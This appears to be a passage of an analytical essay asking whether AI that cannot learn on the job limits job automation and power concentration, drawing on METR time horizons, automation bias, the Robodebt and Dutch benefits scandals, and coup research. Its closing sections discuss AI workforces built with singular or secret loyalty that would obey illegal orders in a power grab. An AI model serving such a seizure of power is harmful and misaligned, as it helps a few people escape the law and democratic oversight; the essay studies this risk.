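Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Patel differently in 2025. He agreed that mass automation of white-collar work would need further progress, but thought that confusion and clumsiness, rather than a lack of learning, were holding models back on most useful tasks. If so, fixed-weight models should be able to take on longer and longer tasks as these faults become less common, and there is good evidence that they have done so.

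METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each takes. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the time the professionals took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated from METR's January 2026 update that the horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, or growing tenfold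 a year.

METR doubts its latest time-horizon estimates, warning on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, though METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a mistake that had affected its results. None of this casts much doubt on the overall growth in time horizons, which happened without any of the models learning on the job.

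But a time horizon doesn't measure the on-the-job learning that Patel says is missing. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and AI, and the professionals who attempt them start without any background on them. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and says that someone who knew the project would be faster. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most work involves other people and has no automatic test of success. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

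METR's time horizon also does not measure how well a worker performs over months in one job. The horizon would need six doublings to grow from 16 hours to 1,024, which is about six months of work. At one doubling every three and a half to seven months, that would take 21 to 42 months. Even then, METR would have measured whether an agent could finish a single project that takes a newcomer 1,000 hours, not whether the agent handled its thousandth claim better than its first.

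The lack of learning may not matter much for some jobs. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand agents could each take one. A job made up of short, separate cases may therefore need neither a long time horizon nor much learning. Karpathy's example is the call centre, where calls are similar, last perhaps ten minutes and involve little beyond the caller and a database. He expected AI to take about 80 per cent of the calls, while people handled the rest and each supervised five AI systems. But he would have waited a year or two before judging the result, because he thought some companies might rehire people they had replaced.

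## The case that institutions and resistance decide the outcome

Patel and his critics argue mainly about what AI will be able to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the outcome depends more on how people and organisations adopt AI, and on what they refuse to let it do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" because they think people can keep it under control by ordinary means such as regulation and auditing, and that its effects on society will take decades to arrive. The word does not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

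On this view, whether AI learns on the job is secondary, because a model that learned would still face the same laws, habits and office routines as one that did not.

### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI's abilities, the products that companies build on them, and the much slower work of reorganising around those products. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. It took them about forty years to learn that electric power could go wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the whole factory around a production line.

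Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made it look accurate in testing but could not help a doctor who had yet to spot the illness.

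Part of the argument resembles Patel's. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a related delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*. A travel-booking agent can learn from failures only after they happen in real use, and customers may not want it to learn on their bookings.

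But Narayanan expects the delay to end even if AI still cannot learn on the job. In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), he said that today's models already have the potential to transform the economy. Even if models stopped improving, he would expect people to remove the obstacles over a couple of decades. He does think that people, unlike AI, can improve their grasp of a problem while they work on it or sleep on it, but he counts this as an obstacle to humanlike AI, not to economic change. If he is right, AI could eventually be used in the housing office even with fixed weights.

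One obstacle is reliability, which his team measured in models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes consistency, which ordinary tests don't measure. A housing office could use a model that always settled the same 70 per cent of claims correctly, because staff could take the rest. A model that failed unpredictably on three claims in ten would get the same score, but staff would have to check every claim. A notes file can correct a repeated error, such as the one about seasonal income, but does less for an error that comes and goes. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and doing high-stakes work.

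Adoption figures partly fit this picture. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, on the same survey question. At that pace it would take about ten more years to reach 80 per cent. But this figure counts firms, so it does not measure how much work each has handed over to AI, and it does not cover electoral commissions or housing offices.

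McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026*, also published in August. Among those with revenue above a billion dollars, 40 per cent were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet fewer than four in ten of all the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this if companies can buy AI much faster than they can reorganise around it. The findings are less reassuring about people's influence, because companies may be expanding their use of AI for fear of falling behind, before most of them gain anything from it. The survey does not show whether that is the reason.

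*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI comparable with earlier technologies. A few years of moderate growth would look much the same whether or not AI is comparable with them, so the adoption figures are better evidence about the present than about the 2030s.

### Concentrated power and the case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power among the systemic risks of AI, along with mass surveillance, inequality and the erosion of democracy. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than a rogue superintelligence. The harm would come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They therefore disagree with Kulveit and colleagues more about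 how far the danger goes than about its direction. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they say little about whether a small group could take a country by force.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI: specifying what it should do, monitoring it and stepping in when it fails. Market forces should drive most of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. How strong this market pressure is depends on whether the errors hurt whoever uses the AI. A company that sends out wrong bills loses customers. A mayor who wants to punish a district loses little when the model wrongly refuses housing claims there, because residents cannot take their claims to a competing housing office.

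They favor resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. In practice this means strengthening the free press, protecting whistleblowers, encouraging competition between AI suppliers and having several regulators instead of one. They oppose nonproliferation, which would limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Such limits would leave AI in fewer hands and make society more fragile, because many services would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

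The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found this convincing about jobs but not about safety. He thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a restriction would help only briefly unless the government kept extending it, first to those models and perhaps eventually to published research. People would then demand the same response to each new technology with dangerous uses, which would permanently expand state power. This is a good argument for anyone worried about power concentration, since the person whom emergency powers over AI ought to restrain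 could end up holding them.

Resilience, the alternative, has a weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan partly admit. It depends on legislators to pass laws, find money and coordinate agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American federal government as bad at this after decades of accumulating veto points. Their examples also come from cybersecurity and biological weapons, where the government is on the defenders' side. If the government is itself the danger, asking it to invest in resilience achieves little, and the veto points that slow good policy may be among people's best protections.

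In his keynote, Narayanan came closer to the fears of Kulveit and colleagues. He said that a future in which AI owned and ran companies and hired and fired people would already be dystopian, however well the AI followed human wishes. He also described losing what little skill he had at tasks he handed over before mastering them, which he called a dependence spiral. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks politics can still prevent the outcome, though he expects this to be hard.

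### The missing conflict

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual disempowerment scenarios underestimate how hard people will fight. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that layoffs that make a company rich enough to lobby for more layoffs could also bring more workers to union meetings and lead voters to elect a government that restricts the company. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Jedlička considers their discussion of revolt far too brief, given how often new technology has led to organised resistance.

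He describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome, and most of them would work with a fixed-weight model. One is interpretation, since people act on what they believe about AI whether or not it is true. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. When a company blames AI for dismissals, the public's anger depends on whether people believe the company, not on what the AI did. Narayanan's team looked at companies that had attributed layoffs of software engineers to AI and found that all were under financial pressure. But interpretation can also weaken resistance, because people who believe that a fixed-weight model could never replace them have little reason to organise before it does.

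Mobilisation turns such beliefs into action. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly over the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising because many are highly skilled. He also expects opposition from people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies. Fixed weights give resisters an advantage, because they can change tactics during a dispute while the model repeats its mistakes. A mistake repeated across a whole city is also good evidence for a court or a newspaper. However, Jedlička says that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects.

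His account of lock-in is less reassuring. An Act of Parliament in 1846 settled a dispute over how far apart British railway companies should lay their rails, and such choices become hard to reverse once everyone has built around them. Lock-in can therefore happen with a technology that does not learn. This does not settle whether people could undo their reliance on fixed models, but lock-in could prolong a loss of influence as easily as it could prevent one.

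Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because countries will adopt AI under different rules. The European Union protects workers and regulates markets more strictly than the United States, while the Communist Party controls both AI and public debate in China. The same fixed-weight model could have different effects in each place, so he is probably right that a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. These differences offer much less protection against a seizure of power, which needs only one country. Jedlička suggests that the Chinese party's control could soften the effects of AI on society, but people worried about power concentration would see that control as the problem.

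The remaining mechanisms are psychological. People can become attached to machines, and they tend to fight back when they feel that something is taking away a freedom they value, which psychologists call reactance. In one experiment Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, so attachment does not seem to require a system that learns from experience. Jedlička expects some people to defend AI companions and others to campaign against them.

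Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI. It could come before any technical breakthrough, because people respond to what they expect. He makes a good case that gradual scenarios leave out important brakes, but he does not specify when each would be strong enough to matter. He accepts that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

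### Pushback in 2026 and the reply to it

Some of the resistance Jedlička predicts has already produced law. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is evidence that a legislature can act while most companies are still working out how to use AI. But the person who must now take part in the decision may never overrule the system. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a human must approve every AI decision, the review tends to become a rubber stamp. The ban also does nothing for workers whom a company never hires because AI does the work.

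A July 2026 letter by AI company staff is a different kind of evidence. The people who build these systems are still hard to replace, so their employers have a reason to listen to them. But a letter does not bind a company, and its signatories would have more influence if they were willing to stop work.

Before Jedlička's article appeared, Kulveit complained in a 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that people who hear the argument tend to assume somebody else will deal with the problem. An economist might leave it to politics, for example, while others expect future AI to solve it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on resilience without explaining who will provide it, but it does not answer Jedlička, who names the people likely to resist, their motives and the precedents for what they might do.

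The original argument about leverage gives a better answer. It implies that resistance counts for more before AI replaces the people who resist than afterwards. Here the doubt about AI learning on the job supports Jedlička, because most workers can still strike as long as AI cannot do whole jobs. But that protection is uneven. Hollywood's writers went on strike while the studios still needed scripts from them. If the housing office replaces thirty-six caseworkers with a model, the caseworkers can still vote, protest and talk to journalists, but they can no longer stop the refusals by striking.

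## Whether the people who handle exceptions keep their power

Exceptions will certainly keep turning up, but it is much less certain that they will give the people who handle them any power. If the housing office replaces thirty-six of its forty caseworkers, the four who remain could still cause the mayor trouble. Sceptics about fixed-weight AI expect workers like these to become indispensable. On Patel's view that a model cannot pick up new knowledge at work, people will have to keep settling unfamiliar cases, so the office will depend on the few who can.

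### Why exceptions keep coming

A fixed-weight model stops learning when its training ends, but the world it works in keeps changing. Engineers call the growing mismatch drift. Several such changes could affect the housing office. Parliament may raise the income limit in January. Rents may rise until an amount that looked suspiciously high in the training data is ordinary. Claimants may start earning through delivery apps that issue no payslips, and a landlord who hears that the office queries contracts without an end date may start adding one.

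A note can cover the income limit, because somebody knows the new figure. But nobody can write one about the landlord's new trick until somebody has noticed it. Retraining on recent cases lowers the share of exceptions, which then rises again until the next update. The office therefore always needs some people, and it needs more just before an update than just after.

Businesses have a similar problem with their own records. In the opinion article *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models*, Nuthalapati (2026), who manages data and AI teams, describes companies with outdated price lists and databases that list the same customer under three slightly different names. An AI system acts on these records quickly and does not spot the errors. In his experience, this is why most AI projects fail in the first months of real use rather than in the demonstration.

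### From 200 clerks to 20

Suppose a larger office settles 10,000 cases a day. Each clerk settles 50, so the office needs 200 clerks. It then buys an AI system that settles 95 per cent of the cases and passes the other 500 to people. These cases are harder and take twice as long, so each clerk settles only 25 a day, and the office now needs 20 clerks.

If the system closes a share *a* of all cases, the office needs 10,000 × (1 − *a*) ÷ 25 = 400 × (1 − *a*) clerks. When conditions change and the system closes only 80 per cent, it needs 80 clerks. Each percentage point drop in the share closed requires four more clerks, and a system that closed only half the cases would save no labour.

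The doubling of the time is an assumption, but an old argument supports something like it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factories and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest. Losing the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who steps in only when something goes wrong lacks that feel, and a clerk who sees only exceptions may likewise lose her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like.

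The sceptics' prediction looks most plausible just after conditions change. The office's 20 clerks can clear 500 exceptions a day, but 2,000 now arrive. The backlog grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 30,000 after four working weeks. To keep up, the office would need 60 more people who know the rules. It cannot find them quickly, so the 20 clerks are in a strong position to ask for higher pay.

On other days they have less leverage than the 200 had. A strike by all 200 clerks would have stopped 10,000 cases a day, but a strike by the 20 stops 500, and the other 9,500 go through as usual. Each clerk now holds up 25 cases instead of 50. A clerk's refusal to work matters more than before only if those 25 cases are much more important to the office than ordinary ones, or if nobody else can do them. For the first year or two somebody else can, because 180 former clerks know the job and many would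 like it back.

A smaller staff is also easier to fill with compliant people. If only one in ten of a mayor's 200 clerks would carry out an improper order, those 20 could not do the work of the whole office, but they would be enough if the office needed only 20 clerks. On the other hand, 20 people who agree to resist can organise more easily than 200.

The 20 clerks also see fewer of the orders they might want to refuse. When clerks did everything, many of them had to see an instruction to turn down claims from one district. If someone puts that instruction in the AI system's settings, the system applies it to the 9,500 cases it closes itself. The clerks get claims with odd payslips from all over the city, and may not notice the change.

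Clerks who do notice may lack the authority to stop it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Those operators had power over the automated system because they could turn it off. An office can choose whether to give its clerks that power. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) criticized some newer automated assessments of vulnerable Australians because even a tribunal that finds a decision wrong can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again.

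### Errors that never reach a clerk

The calculation assumes that the system passes on every case it cannot settle. But a model that has drifted will also close some cases wrongly, and a clerk will see these only if she checks the finished work. Checking each of the 9,500 closed cases for two minutes would take 19,000 minutes, or about 40 clerks working eight hours, twice as many as the exceptions require. An office that bought the system to save on wages will be tempted to leave the checking to the same 20 people, to do when they have time.

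Bainbridge thought people cannot do this job well. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for longer than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The assignment is also odd, since managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge its decisions. Her examples come from plants where a fault can develop within seconds. The argument is weaker for an office, where a clerk can put a file aside and think, but it still applies to a clerk who has hundreds of closed files to look through by the end of the day.

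More recent experiments provide stronger evidence for the same worry. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Errors of omission are the greater danger for the 9,500 closed cases, while errors of commission are the greater danger for any exception that arrives with a suggested answer.

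*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of law and research, summarises several of the experiments. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues found that university students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. In 2019 Green and Chen gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists were less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. This result matters most here because it suggests that expertise is not enough protection.

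The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they thought well of AI. A clerk who must write a justification when she overrules the system, but not when she agrees with it, also has to do extra work to correct it.

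The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation reduces it, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but then the clerk has to work through the case herself, which is the labour the office wanted to save. Explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than finding it, but otherwise they can make people rely on the system even more. An office that badly wanted to catch its errors could therefore catch many of them, but it would save less labour.

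### What a mistake costs the institution

Whether an office pays clerks to handle exceptions depends on how much its mistakes cost it. Suppose a clerk costs €250 a day and can properly handle 25 exceptions in that time, or €10 each. If one wrong decision in fifty leads to a court award of €5,000, the average wrong decision costs the office €100, ten times the cost of having the clerk handle it. If hardly anyone appeals, the office saves €10 per exception by letting the system's answer stand. It saves more if that answer is a refusal, because it also avoids paying the benefit.

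Exceptions therefore protect the people who handle them only if the institution must get the exceptions right. The sceptics' argument assumes that it must. Like the market pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, this argument is weaker for a public office than for a company. It applies to a benefits agency only as far as claimants can make the agency face consequences for its errors, through courts, elections or the press. Agencies of two governments kept making such errors for a long time without using language models.

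### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports, as Information Age explains. If the figures differed, the system sent the person a request for an explanation, and if none came it raised a debt.

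A fruit-picker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly report no income for the other half, when she lives on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would therefore calculate A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging is correct in the imaginary housing office because its regulations require it, but in Australia it broke social security law. People with irregular work were the exceptions, and the scheme treated their irregular income as evidence against them.

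Before Robodebt, the department also compared welfare reports with tax data, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. Robodebt removed that review and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. By Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales Law Society, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

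CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* recounts that officials had hoped to use AI, but Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, warned them that the data might not be good enough. They used simple software with fixed rules instead. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called the system "extremely rigid" and said that it would stay as it was until people changed the rules, in a passage quoted by iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It was like a fixed-weight model without notes in this respect. This rigidity, which the sceptics expect to keep people in their jobs, let one error repeat for more than four years.

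About 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and the Australian news agency AAP reports that it wrongly collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving a notice.

Staff who notice a mistake have little power if their superiors prefer to leave it uncorrected. Robodebt staff recognised that the scheme was flawed but failed to challenge what the system produced, which Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (2023) attributes partly to automation bias. The Royal Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis, so automation bias is not a complete explanation. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the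 Commission's report (2023), public servants went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

Some recipients appealed, and a tribunal often decided in their favour. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme carried on. The people handling these exceptions decided them correctly, but each decision helped one claimant and left the rule in place. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) later recommended that officials report such cases to their seniors and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

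The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion. It has since created thousands of permanent public service jobs, which a minister described as putting the "human" back into human services. Patel's prediction came true in the sense that the state found it needed people, but only after a court had made the errors expensive, which was too late to help the people who had already paid.

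### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case counts more strongly against the idea that having a person in the process is enough, because people were involved throughout. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the tax administration reclaimed childcare benefits from parents it wrongly treated as fraudsters. Software used a risk-scoring model to select suspicious applications, and officials then checked them by hand, but the officials were not free to treat a case as an exception.

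Officials lost that freedom before the software arrived. In 2004 an advisory body recommended a hardship clause, which would have let them depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, essentially on the grounds that an office paying so many benefits had to operate like a machine and exceptions would disrupt its work. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

From 2009 the administration went further than the law required. If it found any error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' contribution, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit, although the parents had already spent it on childcare. The government's lawyer had advised that officials could reclaim less and should judge each case on its merits, but had also called the strict reading of the law "arguable". The administration chose the strict reading, and the highest administrative court upheld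 it until October 2019. Poorer parents faced the largest demands because they got larger benefits. Parents whom officials accused of gross negligence had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and those who could not risked losing their cars or homes.

Officials sometimes stopped payments to every parent at a childcare provider before investigating any of them individually. In 2015 senior officials noted the "dilemma" that perhaps 80 per cent of the parents in such groups had done wrong and 20 per cent had not. This was in effect an estimate of how many exceptions they were getting wrong, though nobody had data to support it. The item stayed on a list of things to raise with politicians for a long time and then disappeared from it, and officials carried on with the practice.

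The administration also had a financial reason not to examine cases too closely. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by cutting the number of mistaken awards, and a clerk who found that a parent was honest did not help to do that.

The inquiry calls the risk model "self-learning" because it learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It was primitive beside today's AI, but unlike Robodebt it was more than a fixed list of rules. Its learning did not protect parents, because a model trained on cases marked "incorrect" adopts its operators' idea of what is incorrect, and here a clerical error could count as fraud. From at least 2016 to 2018, the model also used applicants' nationality in a way that the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. If an institution has the wrong standard, a system that learns on the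 job may apply that standard more efficiently.

Bouwmeester (2023) reports in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that an estimated 26,000 people were wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters. The National Ombudsman had reported on 232 families in 2017, but ministers regarded that case as isolated until 2019. The strict repayment rule ended that year, a decade after it began.

Putting things right took another six years. More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the Dutch government finished assessing their claims at the end of 2025. It had rejected 14,805 parents after a quick first check, then recognised them as victims after a fuller assessment. By the end of 2025 it had paid over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 for each recognised parent, according to its answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

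In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported the opposite error. Citing seven people closely involved, it said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) adds that the finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, the mistakes in both directions had much the same cause, since political pressure decided how carefully officials examined individual cases.

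Both scandals happened in democracies, and the people who ended them were mainly judges, lawyers, members of parliament and an ombudsman. Their power did not come from handling claims, so an AI system that took over the clerks' work would leave them in place, at least at first. Unlike the mayor, neither government was trying to hurt its opponents. Ministers only wanted to save money and reduce fraud.

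### Where institutions still need people to step in

Exceptions look much more like a source of power in companies that suffer from their own mistakes. By mid-August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

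OpenAI produced these figures itself, using an AI system to classify the tasks. An intervention may be anything from a rescue to a one-line reminder, so the figures do not show how much work people still do, only that people are still needed at a company where AI is about as capable as anywhere. OpenAI's researchers know the projects, choose the goals and have good reason to care whether a result is correct, and a wrong result wastes the company's expensive computing time. A clerk in a benefits agency may have no such knowledge, control or incentive.

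AI companies have also begun sending their own people to handle the exceptions. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a company, backed by more than $4 billion, whose engineers move into a client's business, learn how the work is really done and stay until the AI system can handle it. Anthropic had announced a similar company for mid-sized businesses a few days earlier. Nuthalapati, the only source for these details here, works in the industry and may overstate the trend, but the investment fits Patel's claim that models do not learn a job by themselves, since the suppliers are paying people to do that learning.

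This is good for the engineers but less so for the client's staff. The caseworkers in the housing office would have to tell the engineer which landlord invents tenants and which payslips to distrust. Once that is in the system's notes, the office needs the caseworkers less, and the person who knows how to adjust the system when conditions change works for the supplier.

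## How many soldiers, police and officials a power grab has to replace

A mayor can control a housing office by replacing its clerks with AI, but a leader who wants to seize a country also needs soldiers and police to help him, or at least to stay out of the way. They are harder to replace than clerks because much of their work is physical, and their refusal would do more damage to his plan. How much fixed-weight AI adds to the risk of a coup therefore depends on how many soldiers and police it lets a leader do without.

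### Why rulers need other people

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that no dictator is strong enough to control a country by himself. He needs allies to help him prevent an uprising, and he has to keep those allies from turning on him. The allies are usually the greater danger, since insiders removed most of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War. A ruler therefore has to keep his generals content, and they can ask for concessions in return for their support.

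Naunihal Singh, another political scientist, explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) why a coup depends on what soldiers expect of one another. Most of them want to avoid firing on other soldiers or ending up on the losing side. An officer who hears that a coup has begun will therefore try to guess what the other officers will do. He will probably accept the coup if he thinks they will, even if he dislikes the plotters, and is more likely to resist if he thinks they will resist. The same army could let a coup succeed or crush it, depending on what its members believe about each other. This is why plotters have so often tried to broadcast that they have already won.

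Davidson and colleagues cite both books and argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. An automated force would not need rewards and would not wait to see which side was winning.

### Singular loyalty in a company, an army and a government

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it is built to obey one person or a small group, openly and above other rules. A secret loyalty, by contrast, is unknown to the people using the system. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law, but they describe three hypothetical cases in which that pressure fails.

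In the first, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but the managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will carry out orders that are unethical but legal, including some that could make a later coup easier.

In the second setting, an army buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is no time for a long debate. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order.

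In the third, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it.

These scenarios do not require anyone to be planning a coup when the AI system is introduced. A president may want obedient software because it gets things done, and his successor then inherits it. The AI systems do not need to learn on the job in any of the three settings, because their loyalty comes from training and from the instructions they are configured with.

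A power grab could happen sooner in some settings than in others. An obedient AI system in a ministry or an AI company does desk work, so it needs no robots, but replacing soldiers does require them. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production, but say that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. A sceptic about fixed-weight models can fairly object that the military scenario assumes the hardest part is already solved. The government scenario assumes much less, though it requires legislators, judges and officials all to give way.

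### How few soldiers a coup has needed

Davidson and colleagues claim that a few battalions can be enough for a coup, citing three African examples from a 2020 book by Erica De Bruin. They say 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in 1963, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

In February 1964, 150 soldiers seized the government of Gabon, but French troops intervened and put President M'Ba back in office within days. The coup is evidence that a small group can easily take a capital, but it is weaker evidence that one can easily take a country.

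In the other two cases, the coups also depended on soldiers beyond the few who started them. Soglo was a general who had taken power in a coup two years earlier, so Dahomey's soldiers had good reason to expect that governments would fall and that other soldiers would not prevent it. Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup, had already ruled the country for some months in 1979 and was popular in the lower ranks. Ten people could start that coup because many others were willing to join them or would not resist.

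All three are also extreme cases. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A list of the smallest ones leaves out both the larger coups and the small attempts that failed, so it can't show the minimum number of robots a coup would need.

In a successful coup, some people act and many more could stop them but don't. Davidson and colleagues list reasons these others might hold back: fear of bloodshed, intimidation, political pressure, real or apparent public support, confusion that lasts until it is too late, and inertia. AI could replace the 60 soldiers who carried out the coup in Dahomey, but that alone would not give those who could have stopped them a reason to hold back.

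Using robots to seize the capital might even give loyal units a reason to resist. According to Singh, soldiers hesitate partly because they do not want to kill other soldiers, but a unit that destroys a robot kills nobody. Officers might also expect the whole army to unite against the machines, which would make resistance more likely. On the other hand, human plotters sometimes lose their nerve when the first hours go badly, and a force of machines would not have this weakness.

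A small automated force would be more useful to someone who already holds office. A colonel who sends robots to parliament is plainly a rebel, but if a president sends them and claims that an emergency justifies it, officers may not be sure that anything illegal is happening. He only needs them not to intervene while they are unsure.

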